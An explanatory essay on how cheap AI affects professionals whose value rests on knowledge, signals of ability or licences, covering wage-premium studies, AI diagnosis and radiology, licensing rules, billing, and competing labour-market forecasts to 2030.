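Scarce laboratory space protects only the scientists who work at a bench. Most other professionals depend on a credential, and the effect of cheap AI on a credential depends on whether its holder is selling knowledge, evidence of ability or a legal right. The circuit-board engineer's degree gave her knowledge of circuits, and it gave her first employer evidence of her ability before she had designed anything. If she designed bridges, she would probably also need a licence, which would give her the legal right to approve a design. AI competes directly with the knowledge. It could make the evidence of ability stronger or weaker, and it can't take over the legal right until the law changes.

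### Knowledge from school and from practice

Schools mostly teach what people can write down, and language models learn from writing. In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) ask whether language models have already lowered the extra pay that goes with a year of schooling. They separate *codified* knowledge, which people can write down, from *tacit* knowledge, which people learn by doing the work, as a surgeon learns how healthy tissue should feel.

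In their model, a worker's output depends on

F(E + M, T)

where E is the codified knowledge she brings from school, M is the codified knowledge that AI supplies, and T is what she has learned from practice. Suppose one engineer brings 10 units of codified knowledge and a colleague with an extra year at university brings 11, or 10% more. If AI gives each of them another 10 units, they have 20 and 21, and the colleague's advantage is only 5%. Both may be more productive than before, but the extra year adds less to pay.

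The model also assumes that codified and tacit knowledge work best together, so abundant codified knowledge makes tacit knowledge more valuable. People learn fastest in their first years on the job, so early experience should gain the most value. Later experience may lose value, because some of it is skill with tools and routines that AI has made obsolete.

To test this, Levy Yeyati and his coauthors used about 656,000 reports of hourly pay from 2018 to June 2026 in the Current Population Survey, an American household survey. They compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, including software developers and lawyers, with the least exposed quarter, including truck drivers and waiters. Their difference-in-differences analysis tracks the extra pay that goes with one more year of schooling or experience, whereas most studies track pay itself.

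| One more year of | Change in its effect on pay after ChatGPT, exposed against unexposed jobs |
|---|---|
| Schooling | −0.55 points |
| Experience, for someone with 3 years | +0.26 points |
| Experience, for someone with 15 years | No clear change |
| Experience, for someone with 25 years | −0.12 points |

In jobs exposed to AI, each year of schooling added about 7.5% to pay before ChatGPT and about 6.9% afterwards. Over a four-year degree, the loss is roughly 2.2% of pay, or $2,200 a year for someone on $100,000.

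The rows on experience show a rise in the reward for gaining experience, which isn't good news for new graduates because they don't have any yet. Together, the yearly changes raised the pay of someone with 18 years' experience by about 2.8% relative to someone just starting. Pay in exposed jobs also slipped overall, so that a graduate with 15 years' experience earned about 3% less than if her pay had kept pace with unexposed work.

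The estimated fall in the return to schooling is uncertain. The largest yearly fall, 0.91 points, came in the first year after ChatGPT's release, when few firms had reorganised any work around AI. The estimate also depends on how the researchers treat high earners, whose exact pay is not disclosed in the survey and who make up 11.5% of the sample in exposed jobs and 0.7% in other jobs. Levy Yeyati and colleagues infer the missing pay statistically. When they used the Census Bureau's substitute figures instead, the estimated fall shrank from 0.55 points to 0.09.

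They object that those figures give every top earner in a month the same pay, however educated, which removes the differences they want to measure. Applying one pay cap to every year gave a fall of 0.53, which addresses the concern that a 2023 change in the Census Bureau's rules produced the result. The estimate still depends on an assumption about how pay varies among people whose pay the survey doesn't show. Another working paper, by Absawy, used the same survey and found a rising education premium.

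The results for experience hold up in both checks on top earners, but the early-career gain is much weaker with the 2023 exposure scores that most other studies use.

### The graduate premium

Across the American economy, graduates' pay advantage over less-educated workers has shrunk since 2022. *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) puts it at about 87% in 2022 and about 78% in 2026 (0.626 and 0.575 on a logarithmic scale).

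Economists usually explain such changes with a formula:

yearly change in premium = (growth in demand for graduates − growth in their supply) ÷ σ

The graduate pay premium fell by about 1.3 points a year. σ measures how easily employers can substitute graduates for less-educated workers. If σ is 1.6 and the supply of graduates relative to less-educated workers grew by 1% a year, relative demand for graduates must have shrunk by about 1% a year. If relative supply grew by 3%, relative demand still grew by about 1%. The paper concludes that relative demand did fall, for the first sustained period in a series that starts in 1914, and that pay growth slowed most in occupations exposed to AI.

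"Demand" in this formula is whatever supply doesn't explain, so it includes high interest rates and anything else that hurt the employers of graduates. The premium had also stopped growing well before ChatGPT. Robert Valletta of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and two co-authors, using data up to 2023, put this down mainly to new technology no longer favouring graduates as strongly as before. Kaymak, an economist at the Cleveland Fed, dates the decline in graduates' job-finding rate to around 2000, according to Business Journal Daily's *Job advantage for college grads shrinks, economic adviser says*. AI can't explain a trend that old, though Kaymak thinks it might be speeding up the decline.

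A larger supply of graduates can lower the pay premium for a degree without any new technology. In India, the premium fell as colleges expanded. People who graduated before 1980 earned about five times as much as non-graduates, while those who graduated between 2008 and 2012 earned about two and a half times as much, according to *Degrees of Devaluation* (2026). These figures exclude the most disadvantaged castes and tribes, whose premium fell even further. They are raw averages, and the earlier graduates are older, which exaggerates the fall.

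Published figures for the American premium can also seem to contradict each other. econlife's *The Disappearing College Premium* (2026) cites a stagnant gap from the San Francisco Fed and a record high from the New York Fed. Both could be right if one series is a ratio and the other is in dollars. If non-graduates' pay rises from $40,000 to $50,000 and graduates' from $70,000 to $87,500, the premium is 75% both times, but the gap grows from $30,000 to $37,500. A flat premium is also a worse deal for students when tuition is rising, as Valletta says in the Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium*.

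### What employers can infer

A degree can raise someone's pay even if she has forgotten everything she studied, because less able people find degrees harder to get, so having one signals ability. Such a signal works only while it is hard to fake. Suppose half of a firm's applicants are strong, and 80% of the strong ones write a good cover letter, compared with 30% of the weak ones. A good letter then comes from a strong applicant 73% of the time. If AI raises those shares to 90% and 80%, the figure drops to 53%, barely better than picking an applicant at random.

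The trial in Argentina, where AI closed about three-quarters of the gap in quality between emails by more- and less-educated people, suggests that take-home writing tests would also become less useful for comparing applicants. Employers could test people in person instead. They could also rely more on degrees, which take years to earn, though a degree loses its value as a signal too if AI has written the coursework.

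There is little direct evidence on which of these things employers are doing. In Raymond and Dillon's study, firms that adopted Copilot hired engineers who more often had a master's degree or doctorate, and employers advertising for developers increasingly ask for ten years' experience. These findings don't fit the idea that AI is making employers relax their requirements, but they don't measure how many jobs demand a degree.

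AI could also make diplomas less useful by helping firms quickly judge how good someone is. Levy Yeyati and colleagues accept that this could explain their result even if the value of what people learn at school hasn't changed. They also found that early experience gained more value among people with a college credential (0.43 points a year) than among people without one. When AI can polish every application, a record of finished work may be the hardest thing to fake, and new graduates lack one.

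### Diagnosis

Unlike a degree, a licence keeps some of its value even when a machine can supply the same knowledge. Medicine is the clearest case, because AI now does very well at diagnosis, one of the hardest parts of a doctor's training.

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which it announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). In the test, the system or a doctor questions a simulated patient, orders tests that each have an estimated cost, and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians with textbooks and online references were right 36% of the time, and those without them 22%. On more typical emergency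 cases the scores were 80% and 47%.

*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) criticised the 2025 version of this research because its 21 generalists couldn't look anything up or ask a colleague. The new study let doctors use references, which helped them but left them 47 points behind. They still worked alone, whereas a hospital doctor with a baffling patient would call in a specialist. Simulated cases also can't show whether patients do better, and Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital to find out.

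Researchers at Harvard Medical School and that same hospital had already given an OpenAI model the records of real emergency patients, and it matched and often beat doctors (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). Models are worse at listing possible diagnoses early on than at naming the final one, according to a study covered in HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026).

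Even with those limits, a generalist's ability to diagnose from a written case is no longer scarce. It would be reasonable to expect doctors' pay to fall, and people have expected this longest in radiology.

### Why radiologists are still busy

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Many AI tools for radiology followed, and the field accounts for 76% of the AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Yet the number of American radiologists has grown by about 10% in a decade, and their average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. Hinton has since said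 he was speaking only about analysing images.

Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives a slightly earlier average pay of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Prices rose by roughly a third over the same period, so pay rose by only about a tenth after inflation.

Radiology has survived as a profession partly because its software is weak. Most tools look for a single problem in a single type of scan, and accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that didn't supply the training data. Earlier software was worse. Clinics that adopted computer-aided reading of mammograms around 2000 did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. But radiologists in the Swedish screening trial found more cancers with far fewer readings, so this explanation is becoming less convincing.

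Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, staff radiologists spent 36% of their time on it and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans and advising other doctors. If AI did all the reading, a department of 100 would have work for 64, and the number of patients would have to rise by 56% to keep everyone busy. A commenter on Mousa's article objects that many radiologists now work from home and do almost nothing but read. AI that did all the reading would leave these radiologists very little work.

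Demand has grown a lot. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, one hospital's radiologists became 27% more productive at X-rays and 98% more productive at CT scans. No radiologists lost their jobs, because doctors ordered more scans once results came back sooner, and imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Older patients also need more scans, and doctors order some to protect themselves against lawsuits, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026). Waiting times for outpatient results more than doubled between 2014 and 2023, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026), so hospitals have had plenty of work to fill any hours that AI saves. A market report covered in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market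 Outlook* (2026) finds that hospitals buy AI to get through more scans, not to replace radiologists.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The number of scans rose by 16% and the time per scan stayed about the same, but each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled. If those figures cover the same scans, about 40% fewer radiologists were reading them by the end. The others may have moved to different scans rather than lost their jobs. In a specialty with no backlog, though, people could have lost work from the same change.

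The supply of radiologists is also limited. Training takes five or six years after medical school, and the number of places limits how many people can start, though programmes offered a record 1,208 in 2025. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that because of this limited supply, falling demand would reduce radiologists' pay before it reduced their numbers. Neither their pay nor their numbers have fallen so far.

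### What the law reserves

Law and insurance also keep radiologists in work. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurers, pay for a scan's interpretation only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. The FDA lets software assist a doctor if it matches tools already on sale, but the maker of software that works alone must also prove that it will reject any scan it can't read reliably. Many malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed, and one policy carries the label "Absolute AI Exclusion".

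Other professions also reserve some work for licence holders, but seldom all of it. The table gives the usual American rules, which vary by state.

| Field | Needs a licensed person | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology | The final read, if public insurers are to pay | Flagging urgent scans, drafting findings |
| Law | Representing someone else in court | Drafting and research that a lawyer then checks |
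| Audit | The signed opinion on a company's accounts | Checking invoices and records for the auditor |
| Engineering | Sealing plans for buildings and bridges | Most product design inside a manufacturing firm |

Most juniors work in the right-hand column. A law firm that uses AI for research breaks no rule by hiring fewer graduates, so licensing protects the partner who signs the work much better than it protects beginners. Our circuit-board engineer is also in that column, since most states exempt people who design their employer's products from licensing.

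Regulators already allow a few AI tools to read medical images without a doctor. The FDA has cleared IDx-DR to screen adults for diabetic eye disease on its own if the photographs are sharp enough, and its maker covers the clinic for the software's mistakes. European regulators cleared a program in 2022 that reads chest X-rays without a radiologist, according to The Verge Today's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*. American regulators have moved more slowly. In April 2026 the FDA refused a request to exempt some imaging software from review, according to *Closing the AI innovation gap*, written by the company that made the request. Two months later the FDA agreed to give priority to two tools that draft chest X-ray reports, though a radiologist must still review the drafts (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*).

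### Fees

Whether a professional gains from working faster depends on how clients pay. A lawyer who charges $400 an hour and spends ten hours on a contract bills $4,000. If AI cuts the job to four hours, she bills $1,600 and needs two and a half times as many contracts to earn the same. With a fixed fee of $4,000, she would earn $1,000 an hour until a competitor offered a lower fee. Under hourly billing, the client gets the saving immediately, which gives law firms a reason to adopt AI slowly.

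Clients negotiate most legal and accounting fees in private, so falling prices would be hard to see from outside. Lawyers' average real pay rose by 4% between 2022 and 2024, which suggests that AI had not cost them much by then.

The medical licence has guaranteed that a doctor gets paid for each scan, but it hasn't fixed the fee. Jeff Chang, a former radiologist who co-founded a company that sells AI to the profession, told Fortune that the number of scans per radiologist keeps rising while the payment for them keeps falling. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. With that many more scans, a radiologist paid by the scan could take a 20% cut in the fee and still earn the same.

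Insurers can also pay for AI directly. From 2001 Medicare gave radiologists about $7 extra for each mammogram they read with computer help, and by 2010 they used the software on 74% of Medicare mammograms. Medicare dropped the extra payment in 2018, after large studies found no benefit.

### Protecting the public or protecting incomes

Supporters of licensing say it protects people who can't judge the work for themselves. AI strengthens part of that case, because a faulty program could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed, while a bad doctor harms only her own patients. Critics say that professions use licences to keep competitors out. Some years ago, two radiologists' societies wrote to the FDA asking it not to allow autonomous AI yet, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. They cited safety, but their members' incomes were also at stake.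 The LessWrong post reports that patients couldn't legally buy any of ten AI radiology products picked at random.

A rule that requires a human signature protects patients only if the person signing checks the work. In a 2004 trial, breast specialists who had computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a group reading the same films without prompts found 68%, apparently because the first group took the absence of a prompt as a sign that the film was clear. Goldsmith-Pinkham and his co-authors found that radiologists initially rejected 30% of the blood clots that the software flagged, but only 12% by the second year. The radiologists may have learned that the tool was reliable, or stopped looking as hard.

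It is more useful to distinguish rules about performance from rules about people. Any program that meets the performance conditions set for IDx-DR can do the work, so those conditions protect doctors' incomes only until the software is good enough. Medicare's rule on the final read applies however accurate the software becomes, so it would still protect radiologists after the safety argument no longer held. The best argument for the rule is that a patient needs someone to hold responsible, but the maker of IDx-DR has shown that a company can take on that responsibility by contract. The restriction also makes patients wait longer. On balance, the safety case for it was strong with the software of the 2010s, but each trial like the Swedish one weakens it.

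### When a licence keeps pay up

A licence raises pay only if the work it reserves takes up enough of its holders' time. Suppose a state has 100 licensed engineers who each work 2,000 hours a year on plans for small buildings, and each plan takes 40 hours. If AI then does the design, an engineer only has to check and seal each plan.

| Situation | Plans a year | Licensed hours per plan | Engineers needed |
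|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5,000 | 40 | 100 |
| Quick check | 5,000 | 4 | 10 |
| Thorough check | 5,000 | 30 | 75 |
| Quick check, three times the orders | 15,000 | 4 | 30 |
| Quick check, ten times the orders | 50,000 | 4 | 100 |

If each check is quick and the number of orders stays the same, all 100 engineers still have the right to sign, but there is only enough work for ten. They will undercut one another until most of them leave, because the licence limits who can sign but doesn't keep pay up. Radiologists have avoided this because a scan still takes them about as long to read and the number of scans grows every year.

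The risk of a claim sets a minimum fee for an engineer's signature, but it doesn't guarantee the engineer any income, because the money that covers the risk goes to the insurer. If one plan in 1,000 leads to a claim of $500,000, insuring a signature costs at least $500, and nobody will sign for less.

Pay among licence holders could also become more equal, as in Garicano's model of work that always needs a person. This would be better for an average radiologist than for an outstanding one.

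AI could also reduce the number of licence holders. An American engineer usually needs about four years of experience to qualify for a licence, and an accountant needs one or two. If firms give beginners' work to AI and stop hiring beginners, fewer people will qualify, and existing licence holders could charge more for a signature as their colleagues retire.

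## Forecasts and surveys

Nobody has data on whether clients will still need licensed signatures in the 2030s, so people turn to forecasts. Forecasting a technology's abilities is easier than forecasting its effect on jobs, as Hinton's prediction about radiologists showed.

Forecasts also matter because people act on them. Even a wrong forecast can cost a graduate a first job if employers believe it.

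### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (February 2026) is an imagined memo from June 2028, labelled a scenario, not a prediction. In it, American unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from an October 2026 peak.

In the memo's scenario, the crisis begins when companies cut staff to pay for AI. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. The people it laid off spend less, so other companies sell less, and those companies protect their profits by cutting staff and buying AI too. An ordinary recession eventually corrects itself, for example when a building slump leads to lower interest rates and then to more building. The memo's downturn does not correct itself, because AI keeps improving whatever happens to the economy.

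In Citrini Research's scenario, professionals' losses then spread to other workers. In one example, a product manager earning $180,000 loses her job, searches for six months and ends up driving for Uber on $45,000. Hundreds of thousands of people in her position push down pay for existing drivers and service workers. New unemployment claims reach 487,000 a week in 2027, and labour's share of national output falls from 56% in 2024 to 46% in 2028.

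Some of the memo's arithmetic is weak. In the memo, every dollar saved on staff goes into AI, but the company in its own example saves $30 million on staff and spends only $15 million more on AI. The other $15 million becomes profit or lower prices, and people spend some of that money. The memo also claims that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts non-essential consumer spending by 3–4%. It attributes about 75% of that spending to white-collar workers, so if 2% of them, with typical spending habits, stopped it completely, the total would fall by 1.5%. The rest of the fall must come from high earners losing their jobs first, or from people who still have jobs spending less out of fear.

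The post that launched the memo drew 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the memo helped cause that week's fall in share prices. Investors evidently found it plausible, but share prices reflect expected profits and are a poor guide to engineers' pay.

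### Citadel Securities' reply

The trading firm Citadel Securities replied two days later with *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), written by Frank Flight. It argues first that companies won't adopt AI fast enough. A regular survey of American adults had found a steady share using AI every day at work. Technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users gain less from them. But a count of daily users doesn't measure how much work each person hands over. At GitHub, the share of pull requests involving agents more than tripled in a year.

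Flight also predicts that the cost of compute will limit automation, since replacing office work on a large scale would raise the price of computing until people were cheaper. This is a weak limit for work that agents can already do. If compute costs about 3% of what a person would charge, its price would have to rise more than thirtyfold before the person was cheaper.

His economic argument is stronger. Total output and total spending are two ways of measuring the same thing, so if output is rising, somebody must be buying it. Owners of AI companies spend their profits, invest them or pay them in tax, even if they spend a smaller share of their income than workers do. This undermines the memo's idea of "Ghost GDP", or output that never reaches the wider economy. It doesn't rule out the memo's recession, in which output falls too.

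Citadel Securities cites the economist John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that rising productivity would cut the working week to fifteen hours by the early twenty-first century. Productivity did rise, but people mostly chose to buy more rather than work less.

Even if all of this is right, total spending would hold up but professionals' pay could still fall. Our circuit-board engineer's income could halve without a recession. Flight accepts that labour's share of income could collapse if firms could replace nearly everyone cheaply.

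Both sides make their living in financial markets. Citrini's founder, James Van Geelen, sells investment research and has claimed gains of more than 200% on his own portfolio, according to Fortune. His co-author, Alap Shah, is an AI entrepreneur and investor who was once an analyst at Citadel, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. Citadel Securities makes money by trading with investors, who also read what it publishes.

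### Amodei's warning

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known forecast about entry-level workers. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

Amodei forecasts that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear, but that loss would produce only the low end of his 10–20% unemployment range. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, count about 62% of American workers as managers, professionals, sales staff or office staff. If a fifth of those jobs are entry-level and half of that fifth disappears, about 6% of all workers lose their jobs. If none of them found other work, unemployment would rise from 4% to about 10%. To reach 20% the same way, more than half of white-collar jobs would have to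 be entry-level, so the top of Amodei's range requires experienced people to lose their jobs too.

Amodei has since changed his emphasis more than once. In a January 2026 essay he called AI a general substitute for human labour that might create a lasting underclass. In May 2026, appearing with the head of JPMorgan Chase, he used the Jevons argument instead. If AI does 90% of a job, he said, people will do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. He added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause "big disruption" anyway (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). With that rise in productivity, customers would have to buy about ten times as much of the work to keep everyone employed.

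In June Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, repeated his warning, writing that large and lasting job losses might be inherent to AI. IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026) lists the remedies he proposed, including wage insurance for people forced into lower-paid work, tax breaks for firms that keep staff, and a universal basic income if demand for human labour falls permanently.

Amodei's company has an interest in both messages, because warnings advertise how capable its product is and reassurance calms customers and politicians. IT之家 cites a *Business Insider* report that links AI executives' softer tone in 2026 to their companies' plans to sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg acknowledges that Amodei may simply have changed his mind.

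Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, is calmer than its chief executive. According to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026), McCrory wrote in July 2026 that he didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. He pointed out that Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation on the Labor Department's list, but he accepted that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had weakened.

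### Three scenarios for 2030

McCrory is also a co-author of the paper by Korinek and colleagues, which projects pay and jobs over time from assumptions about AI. It describes three scenarios but gives no probabilities for them. "Cognitive" jobs are the 62% described above, and the pay and GDP figures are relative to an economy without AI.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
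| Share of all tasks affected by AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Number of cognitive jobs, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The extreme scenario has about as much unemployment as Citrini's memo and a similar labour share (45%), but no recession. Korinek and colleagues leave out the loop in Citrini's memo, in which layoffs reduce spending and cause more layoffs, so their model can't test it. The memo and the model also differ on electricians and drivers. In the memo, displaced professionals crowd into their work and lower their pay, while in the model, demand for that work grows in a much richer economy and too few people switch to keep up.

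How much of the damage falls on pay and how much on jobs depends on how quickly pay adjusts, which nobody has measured for a shock like this. These are the results for cognitive workers in the extreme scenario.

| How pay adjusts | Pay, relative to no AI | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| At once | −42.2% | 2.6% |
| Half of the gap closes each year | −11.5% | 17.9% |
| A tenth of the gap closes each year | +2.8% | 24.0% |

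Low unemployment therefore does not prove that professionals are safe. In the first row, nearly everyone has a job but earns a little over half of what they otherwise would.

The model gives every cognitive worker the same wage, so a senior engineer and a call-centre agent are interchangeable. It has no separate path for beginners and leaves out advances in robotics. Almost all the differences between the scenarios appear after 2027. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two would show how fast AI is improving and spreading.

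### How soon AI could do everything

Researchers who follow AI closely disagree about what limits its effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily checked work and on open-ended work. Kapoor and Narayanan also wrote *AI Snake Oil*, so they have a reputation for scepticism to defend.

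In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics, where computers can check the results. If Kapoor and his co-authors are right about that gap, mathematics is a poor guide to the rest of professional work.

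In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 debate published by Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil is a sceptic with a stake in automation, as he co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work.

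Patel's forecast of 2030 and Erdil's of 2040 disagree less than they appear to, because Patel's date is for what AI can do and Erdil's is for when it does everything. A decade could easily pass between the two. An engineer's pay depends more on the second date, although beginners could lose out sooner if firms base their hiring on what AI can do.

### Surveys and official projections

Korinek and colleagues also commissioned a survey in August 2026 that asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. These are the answers for four of the tasks.

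| Task | Already | By 2030 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine business emails and documents | 53% | 75% | 19% |
| A working software product | 24% | 58% | 27% |
| A small online business with no employees | 19% | 52% | 32% |
| A Nobel-level scientific discovery | 12% | 39% | 40% |

Many people's impressions of AI are out of date. Agents were already producing working software in August, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three months after 40% of respondents ruled out a discovery of Nobel calibre. Mathematics has no Nobel prize, but few scientific discoveries are bigger than this proof.

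The other questions asked how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would take to find a job in a new occupation. The median answer to the last question was about eight months, compared with three in normal times. When the researchers ran the answers through their model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with 4.2% fewer cognitive jobs by 2030 and cognitive pay 0.6% higher than without AI. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions, and those who skipped some may have been less sure or less interested.

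Workers' fears of losing their jobs to AI have grown faster than job losses in the payroll data, which makes those fears a poor forecast. In a 2026 survey of 12,000 people by the consultancy Mercer, 40% of employees feared losing their job to AI, up from 28% in 2024, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI*.

Employer surveys are more useful when they measure what firms do now. In the Census Bureau's survey of US businesses in late 2025, 18% of firms used AI, and those firms employed 32% of workers. Because these firms use AI for only some of their work, Korinek and colleagues assume that in mid-2026 AI was used for about a tenth of the work it could do or help with.

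The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in each occupation ten years ahead. McCrory notes that the Bureau expects slower growth up to 2034 for technical writers, data entry workers and customer support staff. The Bureau has no commercial interest in its forecasts, but a ten-year projection can miss a sudden change, such as the 17% fall in programmer jobs between 2022 and 2024.

### What would count against each forecast

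Most of these forecasts run past 2028, but each has implications that people can check by then. The cut-offs below are matters of judgement.

| Forecast | Figure that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Citrini's scenario | Unemployment below 6% in June 2028 |
| Citadel Securities | A year of falling consumer spending, after inflation, while output per hour keeps rising |
| Amodei, 2025 | Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed jobs less than 20% below its November 2022 level in May 2028 (it was 11% below in June 2026) |
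| McCrory | Unemployment above 5% in July 2027, with the largest rise in the jobs most exposed to AI |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | A 10% fall in cognitive jobs between mid-2026 and the end of 2028 |
| Patel | The best models still falling short of an employer's normal standard on most staff tasks at the end of 2028 |
| Erdil | A 20% fall in cognitive jobs by the end of 2028 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Jobs for technical writers, data entry workers and customer support staff growing as fast as all jobs from 2026 to 2028 |

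One result can't refute a forecast that gives a probability. If the event that Erdil gave a 20% chance happens, his forecast wasn't necessarily wrong, but the result would favor a forecast of 80% over his by a factor of four.

Nearly all of these tests count jobs, because the forecasters mostly talk about jobs. If professionals' pay adjusts quickly, Citrini, Amodei and Patel could all appear wrong about jobs while engineers' pay falls sharply. That fall would show up first in real starting pay in the exposed professions.
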